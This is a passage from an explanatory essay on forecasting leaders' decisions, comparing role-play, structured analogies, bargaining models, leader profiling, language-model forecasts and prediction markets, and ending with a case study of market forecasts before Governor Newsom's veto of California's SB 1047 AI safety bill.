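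Critics therefore concentrated on the choice of conflicts. Erev and colleagues, and separately Goodwin, suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that this did not threaten his conclusion. He later added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast: the takeover, the pay grade and the Euphrates. The game theorists were right 39% of the time on these, compared with 26% on the earlier five, but the role-players were still right 63% of the time.

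Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, checked whether Green had picked cases that were unusually hard to judge without help. Role-playing cut errors by about half in both the easier and the harder conflicts. Armstrong often writes with Green, so he is not a neutral reviewer. His test also can't show that the conflicts were typical, and Green concedes that nobody can show this.

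The result is also weaker evidence about game theory than it seems. Only 21 of the 558 game theorists Green invited took part in the first study. Some who declined told him that game theory was inappropriate for these problems or that he had given them too little information. He found no evidence that the participants had built formal models, so he mainly tested the hunches of people who know game theory.

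Listing the options is a bigger difficulty for anyone forecasting a live decision. Green compiled most of his lists after the conflicts had ended, so the right answer was always among three to six choices. Statistical models that predict running mates have the same advantage.

Of the cases, only the Euphrates dispute involved the kind of decision that presidents and generals make. Syria had dammed the river, and Syria and Iraq, both military dictatorships, were massing troops. Participants had to predict whether Iraq would attack or Syria would release more water. Nine of ten role-play groups predicted correctly, but so did about half the students who only read the description, which suggests that this was one of the easier cases.

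Green's first study also included a case in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products, with nobody present to speak for consumers. Role-players were right 76% of the time, but the game theorists did better. Armstrong excluded the case from his main comparison because the two sides never interacted. A president's choice of Fed chair is arguably more like that board's decision than like a pay negotiation. Role-play seems more promising for vetoes, tariffs and ultimatums, where the other side responds.

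The method appears to work because participants interact. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked people to imagine themselves in each party's role without acting it out. Across nine conflicts, 27 naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and 103 less experienced students 33%, barely better than the 28% expected by chance. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. ACCA's *A matter of perspective*, an article for accountants, describes 25 experiments by Epley and colleagues on 2,816 people, in which imagining another person's perspective never improved guesses about what that person thought or wanted. Advice to "think like Putin" may therefore do little to help a forecaster who works alone.

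Role-plays can also produce probabilities. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between an association of forecasters and its publisher. Unaided judgment gave a 12% chance that the contract would be canceled, and role-playing gave 42%. The two sides canceled it, so the Brier scores are 0.77 and 0.34. The role-playing forecast was still below 50%, but it would have given the association more reason to prepare for a cancellation.

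A role-play can correctly predict a policy's results and still mislead forecasters about whether a leader will choose it. *Role Playing* (2020) recounts how senior American officers acted out the bombing of North Vietnam and found that limited bombing would fail and that not bombing would be better. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed. A forecaster who expected the president to act on the officers' findings would have made the same mistake as the Europeans who doubted that Putin would invade Ukraine.

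### Comparing past cases

People often compare a crisis with an earlier one, usually whichever comes to mind. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to list several similar cases, rate how similar each was to the current one, and match each outcome to one of the options for the current decision. An administrator then derived the forecast from these answers, so the experts couldn't adjust it to fit their overall impression.

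Suppose an administrator asks an expert whether a president will carry out a tariff threat against an ally. The expert recalls three earlier threats and rates their similarity to this one as 8, 6 and 4 out of 10. The president dropped the first and carried out the other two. If the administrator follows the closest case, the prediction is that the president will drop this threat too. If the administrator weights each case by its similarity, the chance that the president will carry it out is 10 / 18, or 56%. Because the two rules can give different predictions, the administrator has to choose one before seeing the cases.

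In eight conflicts, forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgment. Forty-one experts, working alone, made 60 forecasts with the method and 96 without it. Those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, about as often as the role-play groups. Experts who worked together were no more accurate.

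Experience helped only when experts also used a procedure, since unaided experts did barely better than chance. But the 60% figure comes from a subgroup of an already small sample, and few people have direct experience of anything like a strike on a nuclear program. For tariff threats or vetoes, where someone has already counted dozens or thousands of cases, a base rate is easier to check than three cases chosen by one expert.

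An analyst's own views can also influence the choice of cases. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Gelman (2013) found the general approach appealing but called a later application by Green and Armstrong "disturbingly flawed." They had looked for analogies to "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming." Someone who starts with the word "alarm" will probably collect false alarms, just as someone who calls a troop buildup a bluff will remember other bluffs.

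### Averaging the advisers

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has spent decades calculating political outcomes from the positions of the people who try to influence them. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, starts with three numbers for each person, usually supplied by experts on the country. The position x is what the person is asking for, on a numerical scale. Influence c is how well they could persuade others if everyone tried as hard as possible. Salience s is the priority they give to the issue. In the simplest form, the forecast is the average position weighted by influence and salience:

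forecast = Σ(c × s × x) / Σ(c × s)

Imagine that four advisers disagree about a tariff:

| Adviser | Tariff wanted | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade adviser | 40% | 50 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Treasury secretary | 10% | 100 | 0.60 | 60 |
| Secretary of state | 20% | 60 | 0.50 | 30 |
| Chief of staff | 0% | 80 | 0.25 | 20 |

The weights add up to 160, and the forecast is

(50 × 40 + 60 × 10 + 30 × 20 + 20 × 0) / 160 = 20%

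The trade adviser has the least influence but nearly a third of the total weight, because nothing matters more to him.

Bueno de Mesquita's full models add bargaining. In the older one, every player considers challenging every other, which makes 12 possible challenges among four advisers. The more the issue matters to the person challenged, the more likely he is to resist. If he resists 60% of the time and the challenger wins half of those contests, the challenger has a 70% chance of getting his way (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5). The challenger compares his average gain from a challenge with what he expects if he leaves the other person alone. The newer model adds a fourth number for how much each player prefers a deal to holding firm. Players also revise their beliefs about who is bluffing, and the computer repeats the bargaining until another round would leave the average player worse off.

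The best-known evidence for the older model comes from the CIA. Stanley Feder, a former analyst there, reported that it was right about 90% of the time, and Bueno de Mesquita puts the number of cases at more than 1,700. But he writes that the meaning of the 90% figure is "not as clear as I would like," because most of the evaluations don't explain how they measured accuracy.

Green objected that, in the same CIA evaluation, the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, replied that Green had left out half the finding. The model got the outcome exactly right about 60% of the time and the analysts half as often, and when the two disagreed, the model was right. In a Hoover Institution profile of Bueno de Mesquita, Feder compares getting the outcome exactly right to hitting the bull's-eye instead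 of just the target. If these figures are right, the model made more exact predictions from the analysts' knowledge than the analysts did themselves.

Tetlock, whose study of expert forecasts set the standard for such tests, also objected that a high hit rate doesn't by itself show skill. Someone could be right 90% of the time by predicting no rain in Phoenix, or predict every war by always predicting war. He added that a simple average of several forecasts usually beats individual experts, so the model's success against them doesn't prove that its bargaining part adds anything.

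Bueno de Mesquita answered the first objection by listing questions the CIA had asked, such as who would replace Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. These don't look like easy questions. But the CIA has declassified only the questions, not the dates it asked them, and the list doesn't show how often a simple rule would have answered them correctly.

Bueno de Mesquita says that he and others published hundreds of forecasts, or had them accepted for publication, before the outcomes were known. His 2009 book, for example, correctly predicted that the Copenhagen climate summit would fail, contrary to mainstream opinion. Admirers tend to cite successes like these. The Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game* credits him with predicting Leonid Brezhnev's successor and the Persian Gulf War. These examples are impressive, but judging the method's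 accuracy would require the complete set of forecasts, including the misses.

Researchers can test Tetlock's second objection better on European Union decisions, because they can compare several models on the same data. In one large comparison, Achen found that the simple weighted average did at least as well as the more complex models. Bueno de Mesquita then tested his newer model on nine decisions with complete data. Its average error on a 100-point scale was 8.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the simple weighted average and 21.5 for his older model, the one with the CIA record.

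The newer model's advantage depended on the fourth number, each player's willingness to compromise. When Bueno de Mesquita gave every player the same middling value, the average error rose to about 22 points, almost twice that of the simple average. He argues that the European Union is a hard test because its members cooperate and trade favors, while his models are meant for bargaining under threat. That is reasonable, but it means that much of the evidence on bargaining under threat comes from the CIA's unpublished cases.

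Simple averages do well in other forecasting work too. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, compared methods on 303 questions from the American intelligence tournament. An average that gave more weight to accurate and active forecasters, and was then moved further from 50%, outperformed two kinds of more complex statistical model.

The bargaining method has a different problem when one leader dominates. Its forecast becomes little more than the experts' guess about what that leader wants, which is what the forecaster was trying to find out. Suppose the president in the example wants a 30% tariff and has ten times the Treasury secretary's influence and a salience of 0.8. His weight is 800 out of a total of 960, and the forecast rises from 20% to about 28%. If the experts wrongly believe that he wants 10%, the forecast falls to about 12%.

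The average also needs a scale, so it works for tariff rates and budgets but not for choosing between Kevin Warsh and Rick Rieder, or between striking Iran and not striking it, where a president has no midpoint to pick. For such choices, the method might show which option the advisers favor overall, but somebody still has to judge whether the leader listens to them.

### Profiling a leader from speeches

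If the leader's own inclinations matter most, a forecaster could try to measure them. Psychologists can rarely question a head of state, so they count words in the leader's speeches and interviews. Leadership trait analysis, developed by the political scientist Margaret Hermann, scores seven traits, including distrust of others, the need for power and conceptual complexity. A leader who often uses words such as "possibly" scores high on complexity, and one who prefers "certainly" or "without a doubt" scores low. Researchers then compare the scores with those of other leaders.

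An operational code is a summary of what a leader believes about politics and how to act in it. Nathan Leites introduced the idea around 1950 in his work on Soviet leaders, and Alexander George later turned it into ten questions. Researchers now answer them mainly with software that classifies the leader's verbs. If a leader describes other countries' actions with 60 cooperative verbs and 40 hostile ones, his view of the political world scores (60 − 40) / 100, or +0.2, on a scale from −1 to +1. A second score, for the verbs he uses about himself and his own country, indicates how cooperative he thinks his own side should be.

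Scholars have mainly used these scores to explain decisions after the fact. In 2006, three years after the invasion of Iraq, Stephen Dyson published a study of Tony Blair's answers in Parliament. He found that Blair showed a strong belief that he could control events and low conceptual complexity, and linked these traits to Blair's choices on Iraq. When a researcher already knows the decision and has seven traits to choose from, at least one will probably seem to fit.

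A partial exception is the work of David Winter, Hermann and two colleagues, who drew predictions from profiles of George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev and published a follow-up in 1991 on how accurate they had been. But the predictions were about general tendencies, such as a preference for cooperation, so they are harder to score than a forecast of a particular decision.

Even an accurate profile changes slowly, while a leader can change his mind within days. A score for Trump's distrust of others would have been about the same throughout January 2026, when traders' favorite for Fed chair changed from Warsh to Rieder and back. Speechwriters also draft many of the words that researchers count, and leaders choose their words to influence an audience. A profile might still help a forecaster judge whether a leader is more likely than his predecessors to carry out a threat. Researchers could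 test this by giving the profile to half of a group of forecasters and comparing the two halves' accuracy, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Language models

A language model can read far more speeches and news than a human profiler and turn them into a probability within minutes. Researchers usually give it a question with a deadline, often with recent news articles, and ask how likely the event is. They can then compute its Brier score as they would for a person.

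The main danger in such tests is leakage, where the answer reaches the model before it makes its forecast. Developers train models on text up to a cutoff date, so a test on earlier events partly measures memory. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that using only questions settled after the cutoff doesn't fully solve the problem, because published cutoff dates may be wrong and later training can add newer information. A search tool can also return an article written after the event.

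A little leakage can have a large effect. Suppose a model scores 0.20 on questions it has to forecast, but the answers to one question in five have leaked and it scores almost zero on those. Its average is about 0.16, so it will appear to beat a forecaster who scores 0.18 without any leaked answers.

ForecastBench avoids leakage by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. Its organizers release 1,000 new questions every two weeks and periodically give 200 of them to superforecasters and members of the public. In the first round, in 2024, the median superforecaster clearly beat the best model. Leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did only about as well as the median of people with little or no forecasting experience.

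Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the 2024 ranking doesn't show whether superforecasters are still ahead in late 2026. Stiglitz's language model did slightly better than human players on Supreme Court cases, but he tested it on a past term and couldn't entirely rule out leakage.

ForecastBench scores forecasts on unsettled market questions by their distance from the crowd's latest estimate. A model that copies the market price will do well on this measure, but the measure can't show that a model is more accurate than the market. Some of the models in the 2024 test also received the crowd's forecasts. A fair comparison between models and prediction markets would use only settled questions, record the model's forecast and the market price at the same moment, and hide the price from the model.

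A high overall score on ForecastBench wouldn't show that a model can predict leaders' decisions either, because the benchmark draws equally on nine sources, and five of them are datasets on things such as share prices and the number of protests in a country. As with the intelligence tournaments, nobody seems to have sorted the questions by who decides the outcome.

Some people ask a model to answer as a named leader would. Green and Armstrong's experiments give reason for caution, because asking one model to imagine being Putin resembles role thinking, which barely improved people's forecasts. Having several copies of a model play Putin, his generals and the Ukrainian government, and respond to one another, would be closer to the method that worked for students. Whether models would also gain from the interaction is an open question.

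Leakage is especially hard to avoid in these simulations. If a model was trained on text from after February 2022, its training data includes thousands of accounts of the invasion, and telling it to play Putin in January 2022 won't remove their influence. Green disguised most of his conflicts and threw out the answers of people who correctly identified the newer ones, but a model may identify a famous crisis from the troop numbers alone. A convincing test would use decisions that real leaders haven't made yet, record the simulated leaders' choices in advance, and compare their accuracy with that of a base rate and the market price.

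## Are decisions by a few people harder to predict than outcomes produced by many?

The main argument for thinking that decisions by a few people are harder to predict is that the whims of individuals largely cancel out in a large group. An election forecaster only has to find out which way most voters lean, while someone profiling a leader has to work out what one person will choose.

### How a majority becomes predictable

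Suppose each voter independently has a 60% chance of supporting a proposal. For an odd number of voters n, the chance that a majority supports it is

Σ C(n, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k supporters from n voters. With three voters, that is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 65%. It is about 73% with nine voters and 98% with 101. A forecaster who states these probabilities will average a Brier score of 0.24 for one voter, 0.20 for nine and 0.02 for 101.

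The Marquis de Condorcet used the same arithmetic in 1785 to argue that large groups reach correct verdicts more often than small ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). *Jury Theorems* also notes that a secret ballot doesn't make votes independent. People who never influence one another still see the same evidence and share a language and habits of thought, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

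Suppose news just before the vote is equally likely to help or hurt the proposal. Each voter has a 75% chance of supporting it after good news and a 45% chance after bad news, so the average is still 60%.

| Voters | Chance of a majority in favor, independent votes | Chance of a majority in favor, shared news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 9 | 73% | 66% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% |
| 10,001 | nearly 100% | 50% |

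When voters share the same news, the majority among 10,001 of them is harder to predict than a single voter before the news arrives, because the majority follows the news, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A forecaster who hears the news in time can predict the majority almost perfectly, but she would still be wrong about the single voter 25% of the time after good news and 45% of the time after bad news. To predict a large electorate, she therefore mainly has to measure the voters' average lean.

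Polls measure voters' intentions, but they can all miss in the same direction. Two days before the 2016 presidential election, Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability*, explained why his site, the Princeton Election Consortium, gave Hillary Clinton a 98 to 99% chance while FiveThirtyEight gave her 60 to 70%. By his measure, every state poll would have had to be off by 2.6 points in the same direction to make the race a toss-up. He assumed the typical shared error was under one point. Raising it to 1.1 points would have cut his forecast to 95%. To come close to FiveThirtyEight's figure, he would have had to assume an error of 5 points, which he thought had no precedent.

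Quanta Magazine's *The Devil in the Polling Data* (2016) reports that almost all swing-state polls overstated Clinton's support, by two to six points, in the election Donald Trump won that year. It gives the example of a hypothetical state resembling Michigan, where she led the polls by about 3.5 points. A 99% chance of a Clinton win there falls to 84% if every poll is off by two points, and to 37% if they are off by four, as they were in Michigan. More than 100 million people voted, yet two forecasts of the result disagreed because of one assumption about the polls.

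### Is there anything to discover yet?

Forecasting an election gets much easier once voting ends. Silver writes that prediction markets have impressed him most on election nights, when traders use partial counts to work out a result that voters have already decided. But when traders were guessing Trump's choice of Fed chair in December 2025, he may not have made it yet.

But someone who feels undecided can still be predictable. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked 24 colleagues who were choosing between job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average, they gave their likelier choice only a 66% chance, but 23 of the 24 took it. If leaders are similar, a president who sincerely says he hasn't made up his mind may already be leaning so strongly that a forecaster could give his likelier choice well over a 66% chance. However, 24 academics are a small sample, and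 they weren't being lobbied on television as a president might be.

The University of Miami laboratory study *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026) supports this. Participants acted as if they might make mistakes in the future, although they almost never did. This tendency and a habit of undervaluing future payoffs together explained the behavior of about 90% of participants.

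In other settings, people are too sure of their predictions. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments with more than 10,000 judgments, in which people were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15% when predicting their own and other people's behavior. One reason may be that many such predictions concern good intentions rather than a choice between two offers. *On the psychology of self-prediction* finds that people put too much weight on their current intentions, even when they admit that circumstances could get in the way.

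Researchers can test how well people predict whether they will vote by checking what they said against public records. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, matched 29,403 interviews from three elections with those records. Many people who said they would vote didn't vote, and many who said they wouldn't vote did. Past voting was a better guide than people's own predictions, which were more accurate when people expected to act as they had before.

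These errors make a leader's own statements, and anything a spy or friend learns about his intentions, less useful for prediction. They also put outsiders at less of a disadvantage than they might think. In a study described in The Psychologist, people who knew five facts about someone's view of an upcoming election predicted that person's behavior about as well as the person did. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.51, where 1 would be perfect. Roommates and parents were better than students at predicting how long the students' college romances would last.

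Imperfect self-knowledge is a weak reason to think leaders are especially hard to predict, because voters also have imperfect self-knowledge, and pollsters rely on what voters say about themselves. Forecasters need a record of similar choices, which they have for a governor's vetoes but not for a president's first decision about bombing a nuclear program.

### Leaders who want to be unpredictable

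Some leaders hide their plans on purpose. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) quotes Félix Houphouët-Boigny, president of Ivory Coast for 33 years: "I do not share my decisions." Secrecy keeps a decision from outsiders, but a spy might still uncover it. A leader can make even that harder by choosing at random.

Suppose a commander can attack either of two bases, and his enemy can defend only one. If he attacks the northern base 70% of the time, an enemy who knows this will always defend it and be in the right place 70% of the time. If he tosses a coin instead, the enemy will be right only half the time. Someone who knew everything about the commander except the result of the toss could do no better than a Brier score of 0.25.

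This reasoning applies more to where and when a leader attacks than to whether he attacks at all. Trump set a two-week deadline in June 2025 to mislead Iran about timing, but traders still thought a strike that week was more likely than not. Preparations for a large invasion are also hard to hide, however erratic the leader seems.

Leaders often want people to know what they will do. A central banker wants investors to prepare for a rate cut, and a president who threatens a veto wants Congress to believe him. Deliberate unpredictability therefore makes forecasting harder mainly in conflicts, where the other side would use an accurate forecast against the leader.

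### Forecasts that change the decision

A public forecast can also alter the choice it describes. Suppose a leader who wants surprise has an 80% chance of ordering a strike if the published forecast is below 40%, but only a 10% chance if it is 40% or higher. No published forecast can then be right, since any number below 40% makes the true chance 80%, and any other number makes it 10%. A forecaster who sees the published number and keeps their own forecast private could still give the correct chance.

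The problem is less severe if he reacts gradually. Let the chance of a strike fall steadily from 80% when the published forecast is zero to 30% when it is 100%. If f is the published forecast, it is accurate when

f = 0.8 − 0.5f

which gives about 53%. Trump's tariff threats may work like this, if investors' confidence that he will retreat makes him less likely to do so.

Crowds can react to forecasts too. Wang wrote that the presidential race was "basically settled" and urged readers to work on Senate and House campaigns instead. If enough Clinton supporters in a close state had taken that advice, his forecast would have lowered her chances. But a leader who reacts to a forecast can reverse the whole outcome rather than change a single vote.

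Experimental evidence on this is thin. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if they Expect to Vote* summarizes a study in which everyone asked to predict whether they would vote said they would, and this group then voted at a substantially higher rate than people who weren't asked. J-PAL, a research center that collects randomized trials, describes a replication in a New England town that found no significant effect. Both experiments concern people's predictions about themselves, so they show little about how a president responds to a market price.

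### What limits a leader's choices

The opposing argument is that a leader's office, party, advisers and courts leave him less freedom than he appears to have. Jones and Olken tested how much individual leaders affect economic growth by studying 57 leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They compared growth in the five years before and after each death. They chose these deaths because a bad economy often causes other changes of leader. If leaders make no difference, growth should change no more around a death than at other times in the same country.

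After a leader's death, the variance of changes in economic growth was 31% greater than normal, which implies that the change of leader accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance (0.31 / 1.31) and everything else that affects an economy accounts for the rest. Among autocrats, the excess was 62%, so the leader's share was about 38%. Any effect was hard to find among autocrats who ruled alongside political parties, and the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect.

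The direction of the change in growth was much harder to predict than its size. Growth fell on average by only a tenth of a percentage point after a leader's death, and neither the leader's age nor his time in office helped to predict whether it would rise or fall. China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterward, but in other countries growth slowed after the leader died. Political change after an autocrat's death may be easier to predict. In a later study of assassination attempts since 1875, Jones and Olken found that successful attempts on autocrats led on average to lasting moves toward democracy, according to the Kellogg School of Management (2008).

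These results support the view that institutions make leaders more interchangeable. But leaders' decisions affect growth only indirectly. A democratic president can be free to order a military strike or choose a Fed chair and still have little effect on national income. The lack of a detectable effect could also mean that democratic leaders tend to have similar successors, or that 57 deaths are too few to show a modest effect.

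George Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) deals more directly with decisions. It defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. He argues that change becomes less likely as veto players become more numerous, disagree more with one another and are more united internally. Veto players can't outvote each other, as members of a committee can when a majority decides. If each veto player independently agrees with the same probability, the chance of change is that probability raised to the power of the number of players.

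| Veto players | Chance of change if each agrees 60% of the time | Brier score | Chance of change if each agrees 90% of the time | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.24 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.17 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.07 | 59% | 0.24 |

Additional veto players make a contested change easier to forecast, because it will probably fail, but they make a popular change harder to forecast, because any one of them might block it. We therefore can't tell how predictable a decision is from the number of people involved unless we also know what they want.

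The evidence mostly concerns contested changes. *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999) examined laws on working time and conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments passed fewer significant laws when they had more parties and when those parties were further apart ideologically.

Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, studied constitutional amendments in 94 democracies, which averaged about one every four years. Countries with strict amendment rules rarely changed their constitutions, while those with easy rules varied widely in how often they did, because easy rules allow amendments but don't give anyone a reason to want them. This difference in variation was strong for major amendments but not statistically significant for all amendments together. A forecaster can be fairly confident that a country with strict rules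 won't make a major amendment next year, but knowing that a country has easy rules helps much less.

Researchers disagree about why some constitutions are amended more often than others. Ginsburg and Melton looked at up to 790 constitutions, found that the amendment rules made no measurable difference, and attributed the frequency of amendments to political habits. Tsebelis replies that they included dictatorships, where rulers can ignore the constitution. Habits would also help a forecaster, since a country that has seldom amended its constitution would probably continue to amend it seldom.

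*Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the common view that governments with many veto players can commit to a policy more firmly but adapt to shocks less well. A president acting alone can respond faster, but can also surprise people more. Even so, Trump did only 28% of the things Silverman and O'Brien counted, so it is often better to predict that he won't act, even where he faces few vetoes.

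### Why comparing scores doesn't settle it

Comparing the average Brier score for leaders' decisions with the average for elections does not by itself show which are harder to predict, because exchanges select the two kinds of question differently. They offer a contract on the presidential race in every state, including states where nobody doubts the result, but usually offer one on a governor's signature only if a veto seems possible. The election average therefore includes a larger share of easy questions.

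The length of a contract can also change the score, even when the same people are deciding. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective sampled contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen. If the average prices in that sample were accurate, and every contract was priced at the average for its length, the Brier scores would be 0.09 for a single day, 0.19 for two days to a week and 0.25 for anything longer. The same government would therefore look far more predictable on an exchange that offered mostly single-day contracts.

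The mix of questions matters too. The group counted 8,957 Polymarket contracts on what individual politicians do in a personal capacity and 8,013 on whether someone would say or post a particular word. An average score for individual politicians would therefore mostly measure how well traders predict which words people will use.

Contracts on elections and on leaders' choices can differ even when their lengths and base rates match. Silver's conditions for an accurate market, such as heavy trading, frequent repetition and useful statistical models, are more common for elections than for one leader's choices. Traders may therefore predict leaders' choices less accurately because less money is traded and they get less practice, rather than because those choices are harder to predict.

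A fair comparison would start from a full list of decisions, chosen before anyone knew which would be uncertain. The same forecasters would answer every question at the same time before the deadline, and researchers would compare each group's Brier score B with its base rate r, using

skill = 1 − B / (r(1 − r))

A score of 0.10 means 60% skill if half the events happen, but only about 22% if 15% do. Researchers would also have to count several contracts on one strike as a single case.

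Some large studies have made part of this comparison. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective sorted political contracts by who decides the outcome and measured how often longshots won. Le sorted them by type and time left and measured recalibration slopes. Each measure captures only part of accuracy. Fan and colleagues compared central bank decisions with unscheduled events, but left out the events that never happened.

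American state courts could provide a closer match, because voters choose top judges in some states and governors appoint them in others. The same forecasters could predict who will fill both kinds of vacancy, with the same number of plausible candidates for each. If researchers showed them polls, the test would measure how predictable each kind of choice is in practice. Withholding polls would bring the test closer to measuring whether one governor is harder to predict than an electorate, but would remove the main advantage that election forecasters have.

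## How have forecasts of decisions about AI fared?

Nobody seems to have run a matched comparison of that kind on decisions about AI. There are only a few cases in which people stated a probability before a governor or president acted, often on small markets. The fullest record concerns California's SB 1047. According to Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, the bill would have set a de facto national standard. It would have required companies to run safety tests on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train.

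### The veto of SB 1047

The legislature passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto it. If he did neither, it would become law. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) explains that the bill would make AI companies liable if they skipped required safety measures and their technology later caused major harm. At a Salesforce conference on September 17, Newsom said he was concerned about a "chilling effect" on AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he added.

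That day the bill's chance of becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on Polymarket, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), who writes a newsletter on AI. Three days later, traders on the play-money market Manifold gave it about the same chance. On the question *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, they gave 77% to a veto, 17% to a signature, and 6% to the bill becoming law unsigned. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

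| Date | Market | Chance of becoming law | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 17, before the fall | Polymarket | 46% | 0.21 |
| September 17, after the fall | Polymarket | 20% | 0.04 |
| September 20 | Manifold, three outcomes | 23% | 0.05 |
| September 20 | Manifold, copy of a Metaculus question | 23% | 0.05 |
| September 20 | Manifold, "Will Newsom veto?" | 25% | 0.06 |
| September 20 | Manifold, "Will it become law?" | 26% | 0.07 |

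The 23% in the fourth row comes from Manifold's *Will California Senate Bill 1047*, whose full title begins with the name of the forecasting site Metaculus. It is the Manifold price for a bet on how the Metaculus question would settle, and the volunteers on Metaculus may have given a different probability. The four Manifold prices also aren't independent, because the same people can trade in all four markets and profit from any difference between them.

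Markets therefore did well on this veto once Newsom had spoken, though some thought they should have done better. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, wrote afterward that the veto had been "obvious to everyone paying attention" since Newsom's remark about a chilling effect. Mowshowitz replied that, if so, people had passed up an easy profit. Anyone certain of a veto could have paid about 80 cents for a contract worth a dollar two weeks later, a gain of 25%.

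Ball suggested that there might not have been enough trading, and the market was indeed small. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill?* lists 519 traders on Polymarket and a total volume of $554,000, compared with more than $300 million on the choice of a Fed chair. But Ball already knew the result, so hindsight may have influenced his comment. Newsom had also said on September 17 that he was undecided, according to *California’s AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024). If that was true, a 20% chance of the bill becoming law may have been about right.

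Mowshowitz also checked the stock market, reasoning that if investors thought SB 1047 would badly damage the AI industry, Nvidia and other technology stocks should have risen when the bill's chances fell. He found no substantial movement on September 17 or on the first trading day after the veto, and concluded that the bill couldn't have mattered much to the industry as a whole. The test is weaker than he suggests. If the bill would have cut a company's value by 2%, a 26-point fall in its chances would raise the share price by about half a percent, which is hard to notice in an ordinary day's trading. For the same reason, forecasters can't learn much from share prices about what a governor will do.

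### Which arguments held up

While prices still implied a roughly 50% chance of a veto, people on a discussion forum argued about the right probability. One asked why anyone would go so far above the base rate of about 15% for California governors, since the state's politicians hadn't seemed to find the bill very controversial. The bill's passage in the last days of the session wouldn't have justified a much higher estimate either.

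Others answered that the bill was too unusual for the base rate to apply. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, had publicly opposed it, and one participant believed she had never before publicly opposed a state bill by a California Democrat. Another pointed out that seven Democrats had voted no and that many more had not voted, which he considered a polite way of voting no. Several people thought Newsom wanted to be president and would need support from the technology industry and national party leaders more than state legislators did. One participant put the chance of a veto at about 80%, and another at about 60%.

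There were also reasons to expect Newsom to sign. The bill polled well, he might not want to look soft on big technology companies, and Pelosi would be 88 by the next presidential election, so her support might not help him much.

Someone who stuck with 15% would have a Brier score of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for 60% and 0.04 for 80%. The participant who gave 60% also said he had bet more on a veto than he otherwise would have, as an emotional hedge, so that he would at least win something if the bill failed. Traders who hedge this way push the price away from their own estimates.

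Public opinion was the weakest guide. The polling group AIPI worked with Ball on a neutrally worded question about SB 1047 and found 62% of respondents in favor and 25% against, nearly the same margin as in its earlier polls. But Mowshowitz accepts that most voters had thought little about the bill and didn't much care. A governor takes only a small risk by vetoing a popular bill under those conditions.

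Newsom's political ambitions could explain his veto, but they could also have explained a signature. A year later, when he was considering a similar bill, reporters gave his possible run for president as a reason to sign. Knowing that a politician is ambitious therefore doesn't help a forecaster much unless the forecaster also knows which audience the politician is most worried about.

The best-supported explanation for the veto is opposition from the industry and party leaders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* attributes the veto to both, although the center was on the losing side. Newsom gave a different reason in his veto message, objecting that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security," and ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. Mowshowitz doesn't believe Newsom would have signed a more comprehensive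 bill, and he found only one commentator who took even some of the message at face value.

A reason can't be scored like a probability, but Newsom's next decision partly tested whether narrow scope was the decisive reason for his veto of SB 1047. If it was, he should also have vetoed a 2025 bill that covered only the largest developers, but he signed it. That bill left out the liability provisions that the industry disliked most, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that lobbying influenced the veto, since several other things had also changed by then.

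The base rate looks foolish only if SB 1047 is considered alone. In his veto message Newsom mentioned more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Suppose there were 13 of them and SB 1047 was the only veto. A forecaster who gave all 14 bills a 14% chance of a veto would average

(13 × 0.14² + 0.86²) / 14 = 0.07

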